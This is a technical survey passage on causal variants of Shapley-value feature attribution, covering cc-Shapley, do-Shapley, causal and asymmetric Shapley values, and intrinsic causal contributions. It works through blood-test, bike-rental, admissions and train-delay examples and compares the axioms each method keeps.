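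One response is to calculate the credits for every graph consistent with the data. *Improving Local Explainability by Learning Causal Graphs from Data* (Roos, Gerwinn and colleagues, 2026) does this for causal Shapley values, which apply the do-Shapley formula to a model's output. Its method learns a class of graphs from the data and returns a list of possible explanations. Even when the method learned the wrong class, in most settings its explanations were closer on average to the true causal Shapley values than marginal or conditional Shapley values were. The paper does not test cc-Shapley, but the table above is the same kind of list, and readers can use it to see which credit to trust.

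### Hidden common causes and images

The last row of the blood-test table describes a hidden common cause. Suppose an inherited trait T makes people eat a large breakfast and raises their glucose, while the breakfast itself has no effect on glucose. If exactly the people with the trait eat large breakfasts, the data look the same as before. But preventing the breakfast no longer prevents the high reading, so a high reading remains ambiguous and its credit falls from 7/15 to 2/15.

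The breakfast still gets zero credit, because the proof that cc-Shapley gives no credit to features without an open path also works for graphs with hidden variables. The intervention do(S) deletes the arrows into S from hidden variables too. Estimating the credit for the reading fails, however, because the same data are compatible with two different values. Martin and Haufe assume independent noise terms, which excludes hidden common causes, and they call this assumption typically an oversimplification. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists unobserved common causes among the field's open problems.

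There is a quick test for whether the data and the graph determine do-Shapley values. Witter and colleagues prove that they determine the effect of setting every group of features if and only if they determine the effect of setting each feature alone. This test is not sufficient for cc-Shapley values. In the blood-test example, setting either feature leaves the probability of diabetes at 1/5, with or without the hidden trait, so both single effects are known. The reading's cc-Shapley value still depends on whether the trait exists, because computing it requires knowing how the reading and diabetes vary together after someone sets the breakfast.

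Images raise a more basic problem, because a causal graph assumes that each variable means the same thing in every case, as a glucose reading does. The same pixel can show fur in one photograph and sky in the next, so no single equation describes what causes its brightness. Martin and Haufe say one would first have to learn variables with a stable meaning from the pixels, a task called causal representation learning, which they did not attempt.

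## Intervening on every feature keeps the axioms

Cc-Shapley values fail efficiency and symmetry because each contribution observes one feature and sets the others. The interventions themselves do no harm to the axioms. If someone sets the scored feature too, every contribution becomes the difference between two values of one function, v(S) = E[Y | do(S)], and Shapley's theorem applies as usual. The resulting do-Shapley value is

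φdo(j) = the sum, over all sets S without j, of w(S) × {E[Y | do(X_j, S)] − E[Y | do(S)]}

where w(S) is again the Shapley weight. Jung and colleagues designed it for questions about causes, such as how much sales calls, discounts and reported bugs each contribute to keeping the customers of a video streaming service. In their comparison of methods, Martin and Haufe print E[Y | do(X_j)] as the subtracted term. This must be a misprint, because the empty context would then contribute zero for every feature.

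### Four axioms about causes

Jung and colleagues restate Shapley's conditions in causal terms:

- Perfect assignment: the credits sum to E[Y | do(all features)], on a scale where E[Y] = 0.
- Causal irrelevance: a feature gets zero if setting it never changes the distribution of Y, whatever other features someone has already set.
- Causal symmetry: two features get equal credit if setting either one leads to the same distribution of Y, whatever other features someone has already set.
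- Causal approximation: for every group of features, the members' credits should add up to roughly the effect of setting that group. More exactly, the credits minimise the sum, over all sets S, of ω(S) × {E[Y | do(S)] − the credits of S}², for some positive weights ω(S).

They prove that do-Shapley values are the only credits that satisfy all four axioms. Causal approximation replaces linearity, because the solution of a least-squares problem is a linear function of the numbers it fits, here the values E[Y | do(S)]. Causal irrelevance then forces this function to be a weighted sum of marginal contributions. Causal symmetry makes the weights depend only on the size of the context, and perfect assignment leaves only Shapley's weights. The proof applies the axioms to artificial causal models in which Y is 1 only if every feature in some group is switched on. These models are causal versions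 of the simple games in Shapley's own proof.

The least-squares axiom needs a small correction. Jung and colleagues require bounded weights, but with a finite weight on the full set, the credits in the best fit generally don't add up to the total. In the version of this result that Janzing and colleagues quote, the full set has infinite weight, so the credits must add up to the total. With two features, the fit then differs from both single effects by the same amount. In the first diabetes example, glucose alone added 25 points, body mass index alone added 10, and both together added 45. The Shapley values of 30 and 15 each exceed the single effect by 5.

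Sundararajan and Najmi pointed out that Shapley's own axioms do not determine a value function. The causal axioms do, but only because they use the do-operator, so choosing those axioms already means choosing the value function. Anyone who wants a fever to count as evidence of flu will reject causal irrelevance.

A feature and its exact copy show how causal symmetry works. As before, learning that X1 is positive or high raises the probability of Y from 0.2 to 0.692, a difference of D = 0.492, and only the arrows change:

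| Graph, where X2 always equals X1 | do-Shapley values of X1 and X2 | cc-Shapley values of X1 and X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Y → X1 → X2 (test result and its copy) | 0 and 0 | D and D/2 |
| X2 ← X1 → Y (programmed dose and its display) | D and 0 | D and D/2 |
| X1 → X2 → Y (programmed and delivered dose) | D/2 and D/2 | D/2 and D/2 |

Changing a test result does not affect whether the patient is ill, so the result and its copy both get zero. The do-Shapley values are unequal only for the dose and its display, which have different effects on the patient, so the symmetry axiom does not apply to them.

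Do-Shapley values can rank features very differently from conditional Shapley values. Jung and colleagues simulated an outcome Y = 3V1 + 0.4V2 + V3 + noise under three graphs and ranked the features by their true do-Shapley values. Rankings from their best do-Shapley estimator correlated with the true ranking at 1.0, 0.8 and 0.93, while rankings from conditional Shapley values correlated with it at −0.28, −0.74 and 0.52. These correlations measure how far the two methods diverge, but they can't establish which is preferable because the reference ranking is based on do-Shapley values.

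### Dividing a model's output

Heskes and colleagues had proposed the same formula two years earlier for a trained model's output, f(X), instead of Y. Their causal Shapley values use v(S) = E[f(X) | do(S)]. When there are no hidden common causes, one can compute v(S) by going through the features in causal order, holding those in S at their values and drawing each of the others from its distribution given its direct causes. The average output over many such draws is v(S), and the credits add up to the total shift.

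Setting a feature X_i can change the output in two ways: the model receives a different number for X_i, and other features may respond to the change. Heskes and colleagues split each contribution accordingly:

- The direct effect is the change in the average output when the model receives the new value of X_i but the remaining features keep the distribution they had after do(S).
- The indirect effect is the further change when the remaining features respond to X_i as well.

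A feature's direct and indirect effects add up to its contribution in each ordering, so averaging over orderings splits its total credit into a direct part and an indirect part. Marginal Shapley values contain only direct effects because intervening on a feature never changes the distribution of the remaining features.

Their simplest example is a linear model that uses only the second of its two features, f(x1, x2) = βx2. Both features average 0, and X2 averages αx1 among cases with X1 = x1. Suppose X1 affects X2. If X1 enters first, setting it to x1 moves the expected value of X2 to αx1 and the expected output to αβx1. X2 then moves the output to βx2. If X2 enters first, it gets the whole βx2 and X1 adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, X1 gets half of αβx1. If X1 does not affect X2, it adds nothing in either order.

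| Relation between the features | Example | Causal Shapley value of X1 | Causal Shapley value of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: X1 → X2 | Season and temperature, for bike rentals | αβx1/2 | βx2 − αβx1/2 |
| Fork: X1 ← X2 | Temperature and season, for hotel occupancy | 0 | βx2 |
| Hidden common cause: X1 ← Z → X2 | Obesity and sleep apnoea with a shared genetic cause, for hours of sleep | 0 | βx2 |
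| Cycle: X1 ⇄ X2 | Obesity and sleep apnoea that worsen each other, for hours of sleep | αβx1/2 | βx2 − αβx1/2 |

All of X1's credit is indirect, and all of X2's is direct. The graphs used so far have no loops, so they don't cover the cycle. Heskes and colleagues treat it as two features that keep influencing each other until they reach equilibrium. In that state, setting one feature shifts the other just as observing it would.

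Neither marginal nor conditional Shapley values use the arrows, so each method gives the same answer in all four rows. Marginal values follow the pattern of the fork, and conditional values follow that of the chain.

### Two days at 13 degrees

Some invented numbers make the chain easier to judge. Suppose the average temperature over the year is 15°C and a model predicts 100 more bike rentals for each extra degree. It is 13°C on an autumn day, when 17°C would be normal, and also on a winter day, when 5°C would be normal. The prediction is 200 below average on both days, but the causal credits differ:

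| Day | Causal: season | Causal: temperature | Marginal: season | Marginal: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | +100 | −300 | 0 | −200 |
| Winter | −500 | +300 | 0 | −200 |

With marginal values, the low temperature accounts for everything on both days, whereas causal values also reflect that 13°C is cold for autumn and mild for winter. Heskes and colleagues prefer the causal version because of norm theory in psychology, which holds that people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal in the circumstances.

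They found a similar contrast in records of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. They trained an XGBoost model on a time trend, two variables for the time of year and four for the weather, and assumed that the season affects the weather. On 10 October 2012, it was 13°C and the model predicted 6,117 rentals, which is low for October. On 3 December, it was 13.27°C and the model predicted 6,241, which is high for December. Marginal values explained both days in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. Causal values gave credit to the season as well and explained the two days differently. Asymmetric Shapley values, which allow only some orderings of the features, put most of the emphasis on the season.

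Heskes and colleagues call the causal explanation more natural, but they did not test this with users and say that user studies should. On the bike data, the methods give different explanations of the same real model, but the data include no correct explanation to compare them with.

The method requires an ordering of groups of features and, for each group with several members, an assumption about why they are related, but not a complete causal graph. The bike example uses three ordered groups: trend, season and weather. If the members of a group are related through a hidden common cause, setting one leaves the others unchanged. If they influence each other, setting one has the same consequences as observing it. When all features form a single group, causal Shapley values reduce to marginal values under a hidden common cause and to conditional values under mutual influence, so both methods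 are special cases of this one.

### Changing the input or changing the world

Janzing and colleagues also use the do-operator on a model's output, but they arrive at marginal Shapley values whatever the causal graph looks like. They distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers that someone enters into the model. A patient's weight determines the number in the weight field, and the numbers in all the fields determine the output. Changing a number by hand cuts its link to the patient and has no influence on the other fields. The other inputs keep their usual joint distribution, so

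E[output | do(inputs in S)] = the average of f with the inputs in S fixed and the others drawn from their marginal distribution

This requires knowing only that a program's inputs cause its output. It doesn't matter whether the features cause each other, or whether the disease the model predicts causes the features.

Heskes and colleagues instead intervene on the features in the world. They object that marginal Shapley values leave out root causes that act through other features, such as a genetic marker with a strong indirect effect.

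*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* illustrates the choice with a model that predicts an employee's salary from age, education and seniority, where education affects seniority. To find the value of education alone, one has to fill in the other two features:

- With marginal draws, age and seniority come from the whole workforce, as if education had no influence on promotion.
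- With conditional draws, they come from employees with the same education, as if getting a degree could change someone's age.
- With an intervention in the world, age comes from the whole workforce and seniority responds to the education.

An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses the education field should intervene on the input, because a field the model ignores then gets an attribution of zero. An employee who wonders whether a degree would raise the predicted salary should intervene on the world, because the degree might also lead to a promotion. Both uses of the do-operator are correct, and the dispute is mostly about which question an explanation should answer.

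The names make the dispute harder to follow. Some researchers call marginal values "interventional Shapley values", so Heskes and colleagues called their own values "causal" to avoid confusion. Readers who see "interventional" in a paper or in software therefore have to check where the intervention takes place.

A user who chooses to intervene on the world still has to decide which features should share the credit. In a chain X1 → X2 → Y, both features get credit if both are included. Jung and colleagues point out that a user who wants to credit only direct causes can exclude the other features and recompute the values, which would give X2 all the credit.

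### What the axioms cost in the blood test

In the yes-or-no blood test, the reading G is high if the patient has diabetes (Y), ate a large breakfast (C), or both. The table compares the methods for the two kinds of patient with a high reading. The causal Shapley values explain the best model, f = E[Y | C, G].

| Method | C when C = 1 | G when C = 1 | C when C = 0 | G when C = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
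| Observational Shapley | −1/15 | 1/15 | 1/3 | 7/15 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | 1/15 | 0 | 7/15 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal Shapley | −1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |

The do-Shapley values are zero because no intervention on these features changes the probability of diabetes. They satisfy all four axioms, but a doctor learns nothing about the reading from them. Jung and colleagues assume that Y comes last in the causal order, so symptoms and test results are outside the method's scope.

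Using the model's output restores the reading's credit, but the breakfast gets credit too. For the patient with no large breakfast, the average output is 1/5 to begin with, 1/5 after do(C = 0), 3/5 after do(G = 1) and 1 after setting both features. The credits are

credit of C = 1/2 × (1/5 − 1/5) + 1/2 × (1 − 3/5) = 1/5

credit of G = 1/2 × (3/5 − 1/5) + 1/2 × (1 − 1/5) = 3/5

The values add up to the total shift of 0.8, as efficiency requires. In the original example, which measures carbohydrates in grams, Martin and Haufe likewise found that causal Shapley values assign negative credit to a large breakfast, a result they call false.

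The result seems less objectionable when split into direct and indirect effects. With no context, entering C = 0 in the model while the readings keep their usual distribution raises the average output from 1/5 to 3/5, because a high reading after a small breakfast is a strong sign of diabetes. But skipping the large breakfast also lowers the readings, which brings the average back to 1/5. The direct effect is therefore 2/5 and the indirect effect −2/5. Once someone has set G, only a direct effect of 2/5 remains. Averaged over both contexts, C has a direct effect of 2/5 and an indirect effect of −1/5. This accurately describes the model, even though the breakfast is unrelated to diabetes.

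The patient who has a low reading and ate no large breakfast presents a further difficulty. After do(G = 0), half of the patients combine a large breakfast with a low reading, which never occurs in the data. The model still returns some number a between 0 and 1 for this combination, but nothing in its training determined a. The breakfast's credit is −a/4, so it can be anywhere from −1/4 to 0. Frye and colleagues object that marginal draws rely on impossible inputs, and the same objection applies here. Do-Shapley and cc-Shapley values of the target avoid this problem because they do not involve f.

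### Fewer sets to evaluate

A value function also allows the shortcut mentioned earlier, which reuses results for sets with the same effect on the target. In a chain A → B → Y, setting A makes no difference once B is set, so v({A, B}) = v({B}). In general, a member of a set is redundant if every chain of arrows from it to Y passes through another member. Removing all redundant members leaves an irreducible set.

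Earlier methods derived a formula for each set from the graph and trained models for the terms in it. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* instead trains one causal model on the data and uses it to simulate every intervention. Before each simulation, an algorithm reduces the set and checks whether the result is already stored. In tests on random graphs, this was about ten times as fast as evaluating every set and twice as fast as storing results without reducing the sets. With 100 features and 1,000 random orderings, the gain was smaller (21 minutes instead of 26), probably because so few orderings of so many features seldom lead to the same irreducible set twice.

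Witter and colleagues find all the irreducible sets in advance. Their algorithm finds the largest set in each class of equivalent sets. It starts with the full set and removes, one at a time, each feature that still has an unobstructed route to Y. Each removal produces the largest set of another class. In the chain X1 → X2 → X3 → Y, only X3 has such a route, and removing it leaves {X1, X2}. Removing X2 then leaves {X1}, and removing X1 leaves the empty set. The chain therefore needs four evaluations instead of eight. A chain of 20 features needs 21 instead of 1,048,576, and the do-Shapley values are still exact.

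If there are too many classes to evaluate them all, the user can limit the number of evaluations. The method then evaluates a different class each time and estimates the do-Shapley values from the results. Across 156 datasets, Witter and colleagues often found far fewer classes than sets. However, they learned the causal graphs from the data, and the reduction would be smaller for denser graphs.

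The shortcut saves no computation if every feature is a direct cause of the target, because no feature then blocks another. This is the case when explaining a model that uses all the features, since every input has an arrow to the output. The shortcut therefore helps mainly with do-Shapley values of the target itself, or with models that use only a few of the variables in the graph.

Witter and colleagues' test for whether the data determine the do-Shapley values needs only one check per feature, and a user can run it before training any model. Previously, a user had to check each irreducible set separately and might discover only late in the computation that one failed.

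## Restricting the order of features gives up symmetry alone

Do-Shapley values keep all four axioms by setting every feature. The asymmetric Shapley values of Frye and colleagues instead observe every feature, as ordinary conditional Shapley values do. Causal knowledge affects only the order in which features may be added, for example causes before their effects.

### Unequal weights on the orderings

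The asymmetric Shapley value of feature j is

φw(j) = the sum, over all n! orderings, of w(ordering) × [v(P with j) − v(P)]

where P is the set of features ahead of j, and the weights w are at least zero and sum to 1. Equal weights of 1/n! give the ordinary Shapley value. Frye and colleagues score a model's output, but Martin and Haufe point out that for the best possible model v(S) equals E[Y | S], so the same formula can also score the target. The worked examples below use it that way.

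Three of the axioms hold for any choice of weights:

- Efficiency: the contributions telescope in every ordering, whatever its weight.
- Linearity: each contribution is linear in v, and the weights do not depend on v.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any context adds nothing in any ordering.

Symmetry depends on how the orderings are weighted. If two features meet the symmetry condition, swapping their places in an ordering also swaps their contributions. The two features therefore receive the same credit when all orderings have equal weight, but their credits can differ when the weights are unequal.

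X2 is an exact copy of the test result X1, so whichever enters first adds D = 0.492 and the other adds nothing. If only the ordering X1, X2 has any weight, X1 gets D and X2 gets 0. The credits still sum to the total shift, but they are no longer equal.

The weights on the orderings do not matter when the model is additive and the draws are marginal, because each feature then adds the same amount in every ordering. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) therefore gets identical expressions for symmetric and asymmetric marginal Shapley values in its toy examples.

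### The place of these values in game theory

Game theorists knew these values long before anyone applied them to prediction models. Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, studied what each of Shapley's axioms contributes to the formula. He started from the probabilistic value, which gives each player a weighted average of that player's marginal contributions. The weights are probabilities over contexts and may differ between players. A random-order value is the special case in which all the weights come from one probability distribution over orderings.

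Monderer and Samet (2002), in *Variations on the shapley value*, classify generalizations of the Shapley value by the axiom they no longer require. Quasivalues are the efficient probabilistic values, and semivalues are the symmetric ones. Only the Shapley value is both. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) recounts Weber's proof that a probabilistic value is efficient if and only if it is a random-order value. Quasivalues, random-order values and asymmetric Shapley values are therefore the same class.

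| Class | Source of the weights | Efficiency | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic values | Any probabilities over contexts, separately for each player | Can fail | Can fail |
| Semivalues | Probabilities that depend only on the size of the context | Can fail | Holds |
| Random-order values | One distribution over orderings | Holds | Can fail |
| Shapley value | Equal weight on every ordering | Holds | Holds |

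Both failures occur in the glove market, where R owns the only right glove and A and B each own a left one. The Banzhaf value, a semivalue that weights all contexts equally, gives 3/4 to R and 1/4 each to A and B, which adds up to 1.25 dollars for a pair that sells for one dollar. The random-order value that uses only the ordering R, A, B gives the whole dollar to A. This total is correct, but B gets nothing despite owning the same kind of glove as A.

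Cc-Shapley doesn't fit anywhere in the table, because its contributions generally come from no value function.

Frye and colleagues write that asymmetric values uniquely satisfy efficiency, linearity and the null player axiom. This claim also needs monotonicity, which Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026) include when they cite Weber's theorem in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*. Monotonicity requires that no player gets negative credit in a game where adding a player never lowers the value. Without it, the ordering X1, X2 could have a weight of 2 and the reverse ordering a weight of −1. The three axioms would still hold, but the test result would get 2D and its copy −D, even though a positive copy never counts against the disease.

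In *Shapley-like values without symmetry*, Clark and Montgomery-Smith (2018) derive the same class from a different condition. They require each player's credit to lie between that player's smallest and largest marginal contributions. Every linear and efficient rule that meets this condition is a mixture of single orderings.

### Causes first or effects first

Frye and colleagues argue against symmetry for features that determine each other. If one such feature causes the other, a user might want to credit only the cause, which also shortens the explanation. Lee and colleagues make a similar case about people who contribute data or ideas. Under symmetry, someone who copies another person's work gets an equal share of the reward. Lee and colleagues call this a copier attack.

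Putting the original first solves the problem of duplicate columns. The original test result gets an asymmetric value of D and its copies get zero, however many there are and whether or not the software made each copy from the previous one.

Frye and colleagues describe two ways to choose the weights. The cause-first weighting, which they call distal, gives equal weight to every ordering that puts known causes before their effects, and no weight to the rest. The effect-first weighting, which they call proximate, does the same for orderings that put effects before their known causes. Neither requires a complete causal graph. A user who knows only that age comes before education can impose that one restriction. Without any causal knowledge, the result is the ordinary Shapley value.

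With a complete graph, the restriction can also save a lot of computation. In *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023) studied a mobile phone network with ten groups of features. The causal graph allowed 1,134 orderings, but only 62 sets of groups could form the start of one, so they needed 62 models instead of 1,024. In *Beyond Shapley*, Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola prove a stronger result for data in which one feature is the parent of all the others. Exact conditional Shapley values are then intractable even for trivial models, but asymmetric values can be computed in polynomial time for decision trees, because the parent comes first in every allowed ordering and the other features are independent once its value is fixed.

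The target has no place in the orderings, because only features enter. This makes asymmetric values less sensitive to the graph than cc-Shapley values are:

| Graph, where X2 always equals X1 | Cause-first credits of X1 and X2 | Effect-first credits | cc-Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y → X1 → X2 (test result and its copy) | D and 0 | 0 and D | D and D/2 |
| X2 ← X1 → Y (programmed dose and its display) | D and 0 | 0 and D | D and D/2 |
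| X1 → X2 → Y (programmed and delivered dose) | D and 0 | 0 and D | D/2 and D/2 |

Both weightings in the last row are defensible. A hospital would credit the programmed dose if it wanted to know which decision led to the side effect, or the delivered dose if it wanted to know what acted on the patient.

The bike rental example shows how strongly the cause-first weighting favours root causes. It gives the season +200 rentals and the temperature −400 on an autumn day at 13°C, and −1,000 and +800 on a winter day at the same temperature. Causal Shapley values give the season half as much on each day because they average over both orders. Heskes and colleagues don't consider either answer right in general. According to one theory, people judge causes by sampling several possible scenarios, which fits the average. According to another, people mostly blame or credit the first cause in a chain of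 events over time, which fits the cause-first order.

### Income, admissions and seizures

Frye and colleagues tried their method on three kinds of data. For each feature, they averaged its credit for the predicted probability of the correct class over many cases. These averages divide the model's accuracy among the features, where accuracy means how often a label drawn at random from the predicted probabilities is correct.

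The first model was a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. Frye and colleagues put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which include education, marital status and occupation. Only one in 495 orderings meets this restriction. Sex had a fairly small conditional Shapley value but the largest asymmetric value, about 3 percentage points of accuracy. That is a lot for this dataset, because always predicting the more common income class would be right for 76 per cent of people, and the network is right for 85 per cent.

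Sex gains so much because it predicts marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, and now gets the credit for the information about income that it shares with them. Any feature closely related to the others would gain from being placed first in the assumed order, so the experiment shows how the causal assumption changes the credits but cannot test whether the assumption is right.

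The college admissions experiment used two artificial datasets with gender, department and test score as features. In the first, the college admitted 62 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women, only because more women applied to the more competitive department. In the second, men at the college also recommended other men more often than women, and the data did not record these referrals. The admission rates were similar, at 64 and 36 per cent. Ordinary Shapley values give gender some credit in both cases, so they cannot be used to distinguish the two.

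Frye and colleagues therefore used an effect-first order, in which the department enters before gender. Gender's credit then measures how much gender adds among people who applied to the same department. This credit vanished for the first dataset and was clearly above zero for the second, so the test found the hidden unfairness.

This works because nothing except gender influences the choice of department in these datasets. Suppose school background, unrecorded in the data, affected both department choice and the chance of admission. The department would then be a collider between gender and school background. Among applicants to the same department, gender would be associated with background and would get credit even if the college treated men and women alike. An effect-first order can therefore bring back the kind of misleading credit that cc-Shapley removes.

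The third dataset contains one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps and a label for whether the patient was having a seizure. Frye and colleagues let the steps enter only in order of time, which leaves a single ordering. The asymmetric values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole second. The researchers also trained a separate model on each initial stretch of the recording to check what the values mean. These models' accuracies closely matched the running total of the asymmetric values.

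The match confirms that a step's credit is the accuracy gained by adding it to all earlier steps. Most seizures last 30 to 120 seconds and each recording starts at an arbitrary moment, so no part of a recording, including the start, is systematically more informative. Adding the steps in reverse order would presumably move the credit to the end.

### No credit for the breakfast, and the right total

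In the yes-or-no blood test, breakfast C affects the reading G, so C must enter first. C gets E[Y | C] − E[Y] = 0, and G gets the whole total shift:

| Patient | Total shift | Asymmetric value of C | Asymmetric value of G | cc-Shapley value of C | cc-Shapley value of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1, G = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/15 |
| C = 0, G = 1 | 4/5 | 0 | 4/5 | 0 | 7/15 |
| C = 0, G = 0 | −1/5 | 0 | −1/5 | 0 | −1/5 |

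Martin and Haufe found the same pattern in their original breakfast example, and among the alternatives they compared, this was the only one that credited the reading but not the breakfast. The result extends to every feature X_j without an open path to the target, provided that the ordering respects the full causal graph and there are no hidden common causes. It follows from the local Markov property, by which a variable is independent of everything it does not affect once its direct causes are fixed:

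1. The target cannot be a direct cause of X_j, because that would be an open path. All direct causes of X_j are therefore features, and they enter before X_j.
2. The effects of X_j enter after it, so none of them is in its context. The target is not an effect of X_j either.
3. By the local Markov property, the target and the other features in the context together carry no information about X_j beyond what its direct causes contain. X_j and Y are therefore independent given the whole context.
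4. Every contribution of X_j in an allowed ordering is zero, and so is its credit.

Removing the suppressor's credit therefore does not require giving up efficiency. Cc-Shapley loses efficiency because it also scores each feature in contexts that a cause-first order rules out, including the empty one. Martin and Haufe consider the empty context important, and the original example suggests why. For the patient with a reading of 140 after an intake of 100, the asymmetric value of the reading is −0.13, while its cc-Shapley value is 0.17, because the asymmetric method scores the reading only after the breakfast.

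The breakfast's zero credit also depends on knowing whether C or G comes first. If the analyst does not know, both orderings count equally, and the breakfast again gets its observational credit of 1/3 when C = 0 and G = 1. With the effect-first order it gets 2/3. Both orderings also count equally if a hidden trait causes both the large breakfast and the high reading, because there is then no arrow between C and G to rule out either one. Cc-Shapley still gives the breakfast zero in that case, so its guarantee is stronger.

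### The same chain in two directions

Some of the proof's assumptions are unnecessary. It works for any feature that does not affect the target and is not a direct effect of it. In the example of the summer day with busy hotels, the hotels therefore get 0 credit and the season gets the whole shift of 100 rentals, whereas cc-Shapley gave the hotels 30 and the season 100.

The same reasoning leads to Martin and Haufe's main objection, which is that X gets credit in the chain X → M → Y but not in its reverse, Y → M → X, even though it is equally far from the target Y in both. In the first chain, X enters before M and gets E[Y | X] − E[Y], which is generally not zero. In the second, M enters first, and X adds nothing because M already contains everything X reveals about Y.

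The laboratory result and its imperfect record, where the software makes a mistake for 1 per cent of patients, put numbers on this. The record plays the part of X, and both entries are positive:

| Graph | Asymmetric value of laboratory result | Asymmetric value of record | cc-Shapley value of laboratory result | cc-Shapley value of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease → laboratory result → record | 0.492 | 0 | 0.492 | 0.237 |
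| Record → laboratory result → disease | 0.018 | 0.474 | 0.255 | 0.237 |

The second graph makes little medical sense, but it fits the same data. Reversing the arrows moves nearly all the asymmetric credit from one feature to the other.

Martin and Haufe call asymmetric values inconsistent. A defender could answer that they apply the same rule in both directions, giving a feature credit only for information its causes have not already provided. An analyst who wants to avoid counting the same evidence twice may prefer that rule. It is less suitable for finding out whether a feature is informative, because a zero can mean either that the feature is unrelated to the target or that it repeats information from one of its causes.

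### A causal link of zero strength

Heskes and colleagues object that asymmetric values can change even when nothing in the world does. Their example is XOR with two independent features, where each gets 1/4 if the output is 1. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from X1 to X2, the features stay independent, but only the ordering X1, X2 is allowed. X1 adds nothing on its own and X2 then determines the output, so the credits change to 0 and 1/2. For an output of 0, they change from −1/4 each to 0 and −1/2.

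Cc-Shapley values stay at 1/4 each because they depend on the arrows only through the distributions that result from interventions, and an arrow with zero strength does not change those distributions. Causal Shapley values do not change either.

A very weak link causes nearly the same jump as an arrow of zero strength, so the problem remains even if zero-strength arrows are left out of the graph because they aren't causal links. Suppose X1 affects X2 just enough that the two agree in 52 per cent of cases instead of 50. At X1 = 1 and X2 = 0, the asymmetric values are 0 and 0.52, while the cc-Shapley values are 0.25 and 0.26. It is hard to establish from data whether such a weak link exists, and the answer greatly changes the asymmetric values.

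A better reply could use the method of Lee and colleagues, which makes violations of an order less likely instead of forbidding them. They developed it for rankings with conflicting preferences, such as votes on language models. Each ordering has a weight proportional to exp(−β × the total strength of the priorities it violates), where β sets how much violations matter. A priority of zero strength has no effect, so X1 and X2 each get 1/4 again in the XOR example. If β times the strength is 1, the ordering X2, X1 still has a weight of 0.27, and the credits are 0.13 for X1 and 0.37 for X2.

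In the blood test, the same penalty also gives a weight of 0.27 to the ordering that puts the reading before the breakfast, so the absence of a large breakfast gets a misleading credit of 0.18. A larger penalty reduces this credit, but only an absolute ban on that ordering removes it. Lee and colleagues say that β expresses the user's preference and recommend reporting results for a range of values.

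### Interactions go to the last feature

The XOR example is one case of a wider problem that Kelen and colleagues examined. People looking for root causes use the cause-first order because they expect early features to get more credit. This works when features carry overlapping information, since the first to enter gets credit for the overlap. But when features are informative only in combination, the last to enter gets the credit for the combination.

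Kelen and colleagues measured credit by how much each feature reduces the variance of the target. One of their examples is T = (2X1 + 2X2)², where X1 and X2 are independent standard normal variables. The two features are interchangeable in this formula, and the variance of T is 128. If X1 enters first, it gets 32 and X2 gets the remaining 96. For T = X1 × X2, the feature that enters second gets all the credit.

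They found such a case in real data on violent crime in American communities. On its own, the share of residents aged 12 to 29 reduces the variance of the crime rate by 7.58 per cent, and the share of men who have never married reduces it by 9.22 per cent. Together they reduce it by 22.70 per cent, more than the sum of the two, although their correlation of 0.79 would suggest a lot of overlap. If age enters first, as the earlier cause, it gets 7.58 per cent and marriage gets the remaining 15.12.

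As a remedy, Kelen and colleagues propose generalised additive models, which predict the target by summing one function of each feature and so cannot represent interactions. With such a model, the two crime features together explain 10.83 per cent, and the second to enter gets only 3.25. They prove that, with additive models, the order does not affect credits if the features are independent. However, both inputs of an XOR then get zero, so the explanation omits their interaction. Using an additive model can also make predictions worse. Across all features, it leaves 41 per cent of the variance in crime unexplained, compared with 38 per cent for an unrestricted model. For air pollution in five Chinese cities, the figures are 83 and 63 per cent.

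One of their counterexamples holds even in linear models. Let A and B be independent with equal variance, and let X1 = 0.1A + B, X2 = 0.1A − B and T = A. Each feature alone explains about 1 per cent of the variance in T, but 5X1 + 5X2 recovers T exactly, so whichever feature enters second is credited with the other 99 per cent. Kelen and colleagues call this quite unnatural and did not detect anything like it in their datasets. But it has the same structure as the brain recording in which one channel cancels the heartbeat in another, so it may be fairly common in fields where measurements share a source of noise.

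## Giving credit to noise terms or causal links instead of features

The methods so far all treat features as the players. A third way to combine causal structure with credits that add up to the total is to divide the total among other players, either the independent noise terms of a structural causal model or the arrows of its graph. But most users still want credits for features, and converting the credits back has a drawback that differs from method to method.

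### What each variable adds of its own

Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, use an example in which train A runs late and delays train B, which delays train C. They ask what would happen to C's delay if B had added nothing to the delay it inherited from A, rather than if B had run on time. They call the answer B's intrinsic causal contribution.

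To calculate it, one substitutes the structural equations into each other until the target depends only on noise terms. If the delays are A = N_A, B = A + N_B and C = B + N_C, then C = N_A + N_B + N_C. The players are the noise terms, and the value v(T) is minus the variance of C that remains, on average, once the noise terms in T are known. Shapley's formula then averages the contributions as usual. If the target is categorical, entropy can replace variance.

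If the noise terms have standard deviations of 3, 2 and 1 minutes, their variances are 9, 4 and 1, and C's delay has a variance of 14. Learning N_B reduces this variance by 4 whatever else is known, so the contributions are 9 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C itself. In the published version of the paper, Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2024) show that linear models always reduce to this kind of simple analysis of variance.

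Ordinary interventions divide the variance differently. Setting A's delay removes 9, setting B's removes 13, and setting both also removes 13. The Shapley values are then 4.5 for A and 8.5 for B, because B also gets credit for delay that it only passed on. If B only copied A's delay, this method would give them 4.5 each, while the intrinsic contributions would be 9 for A and 0 for B.

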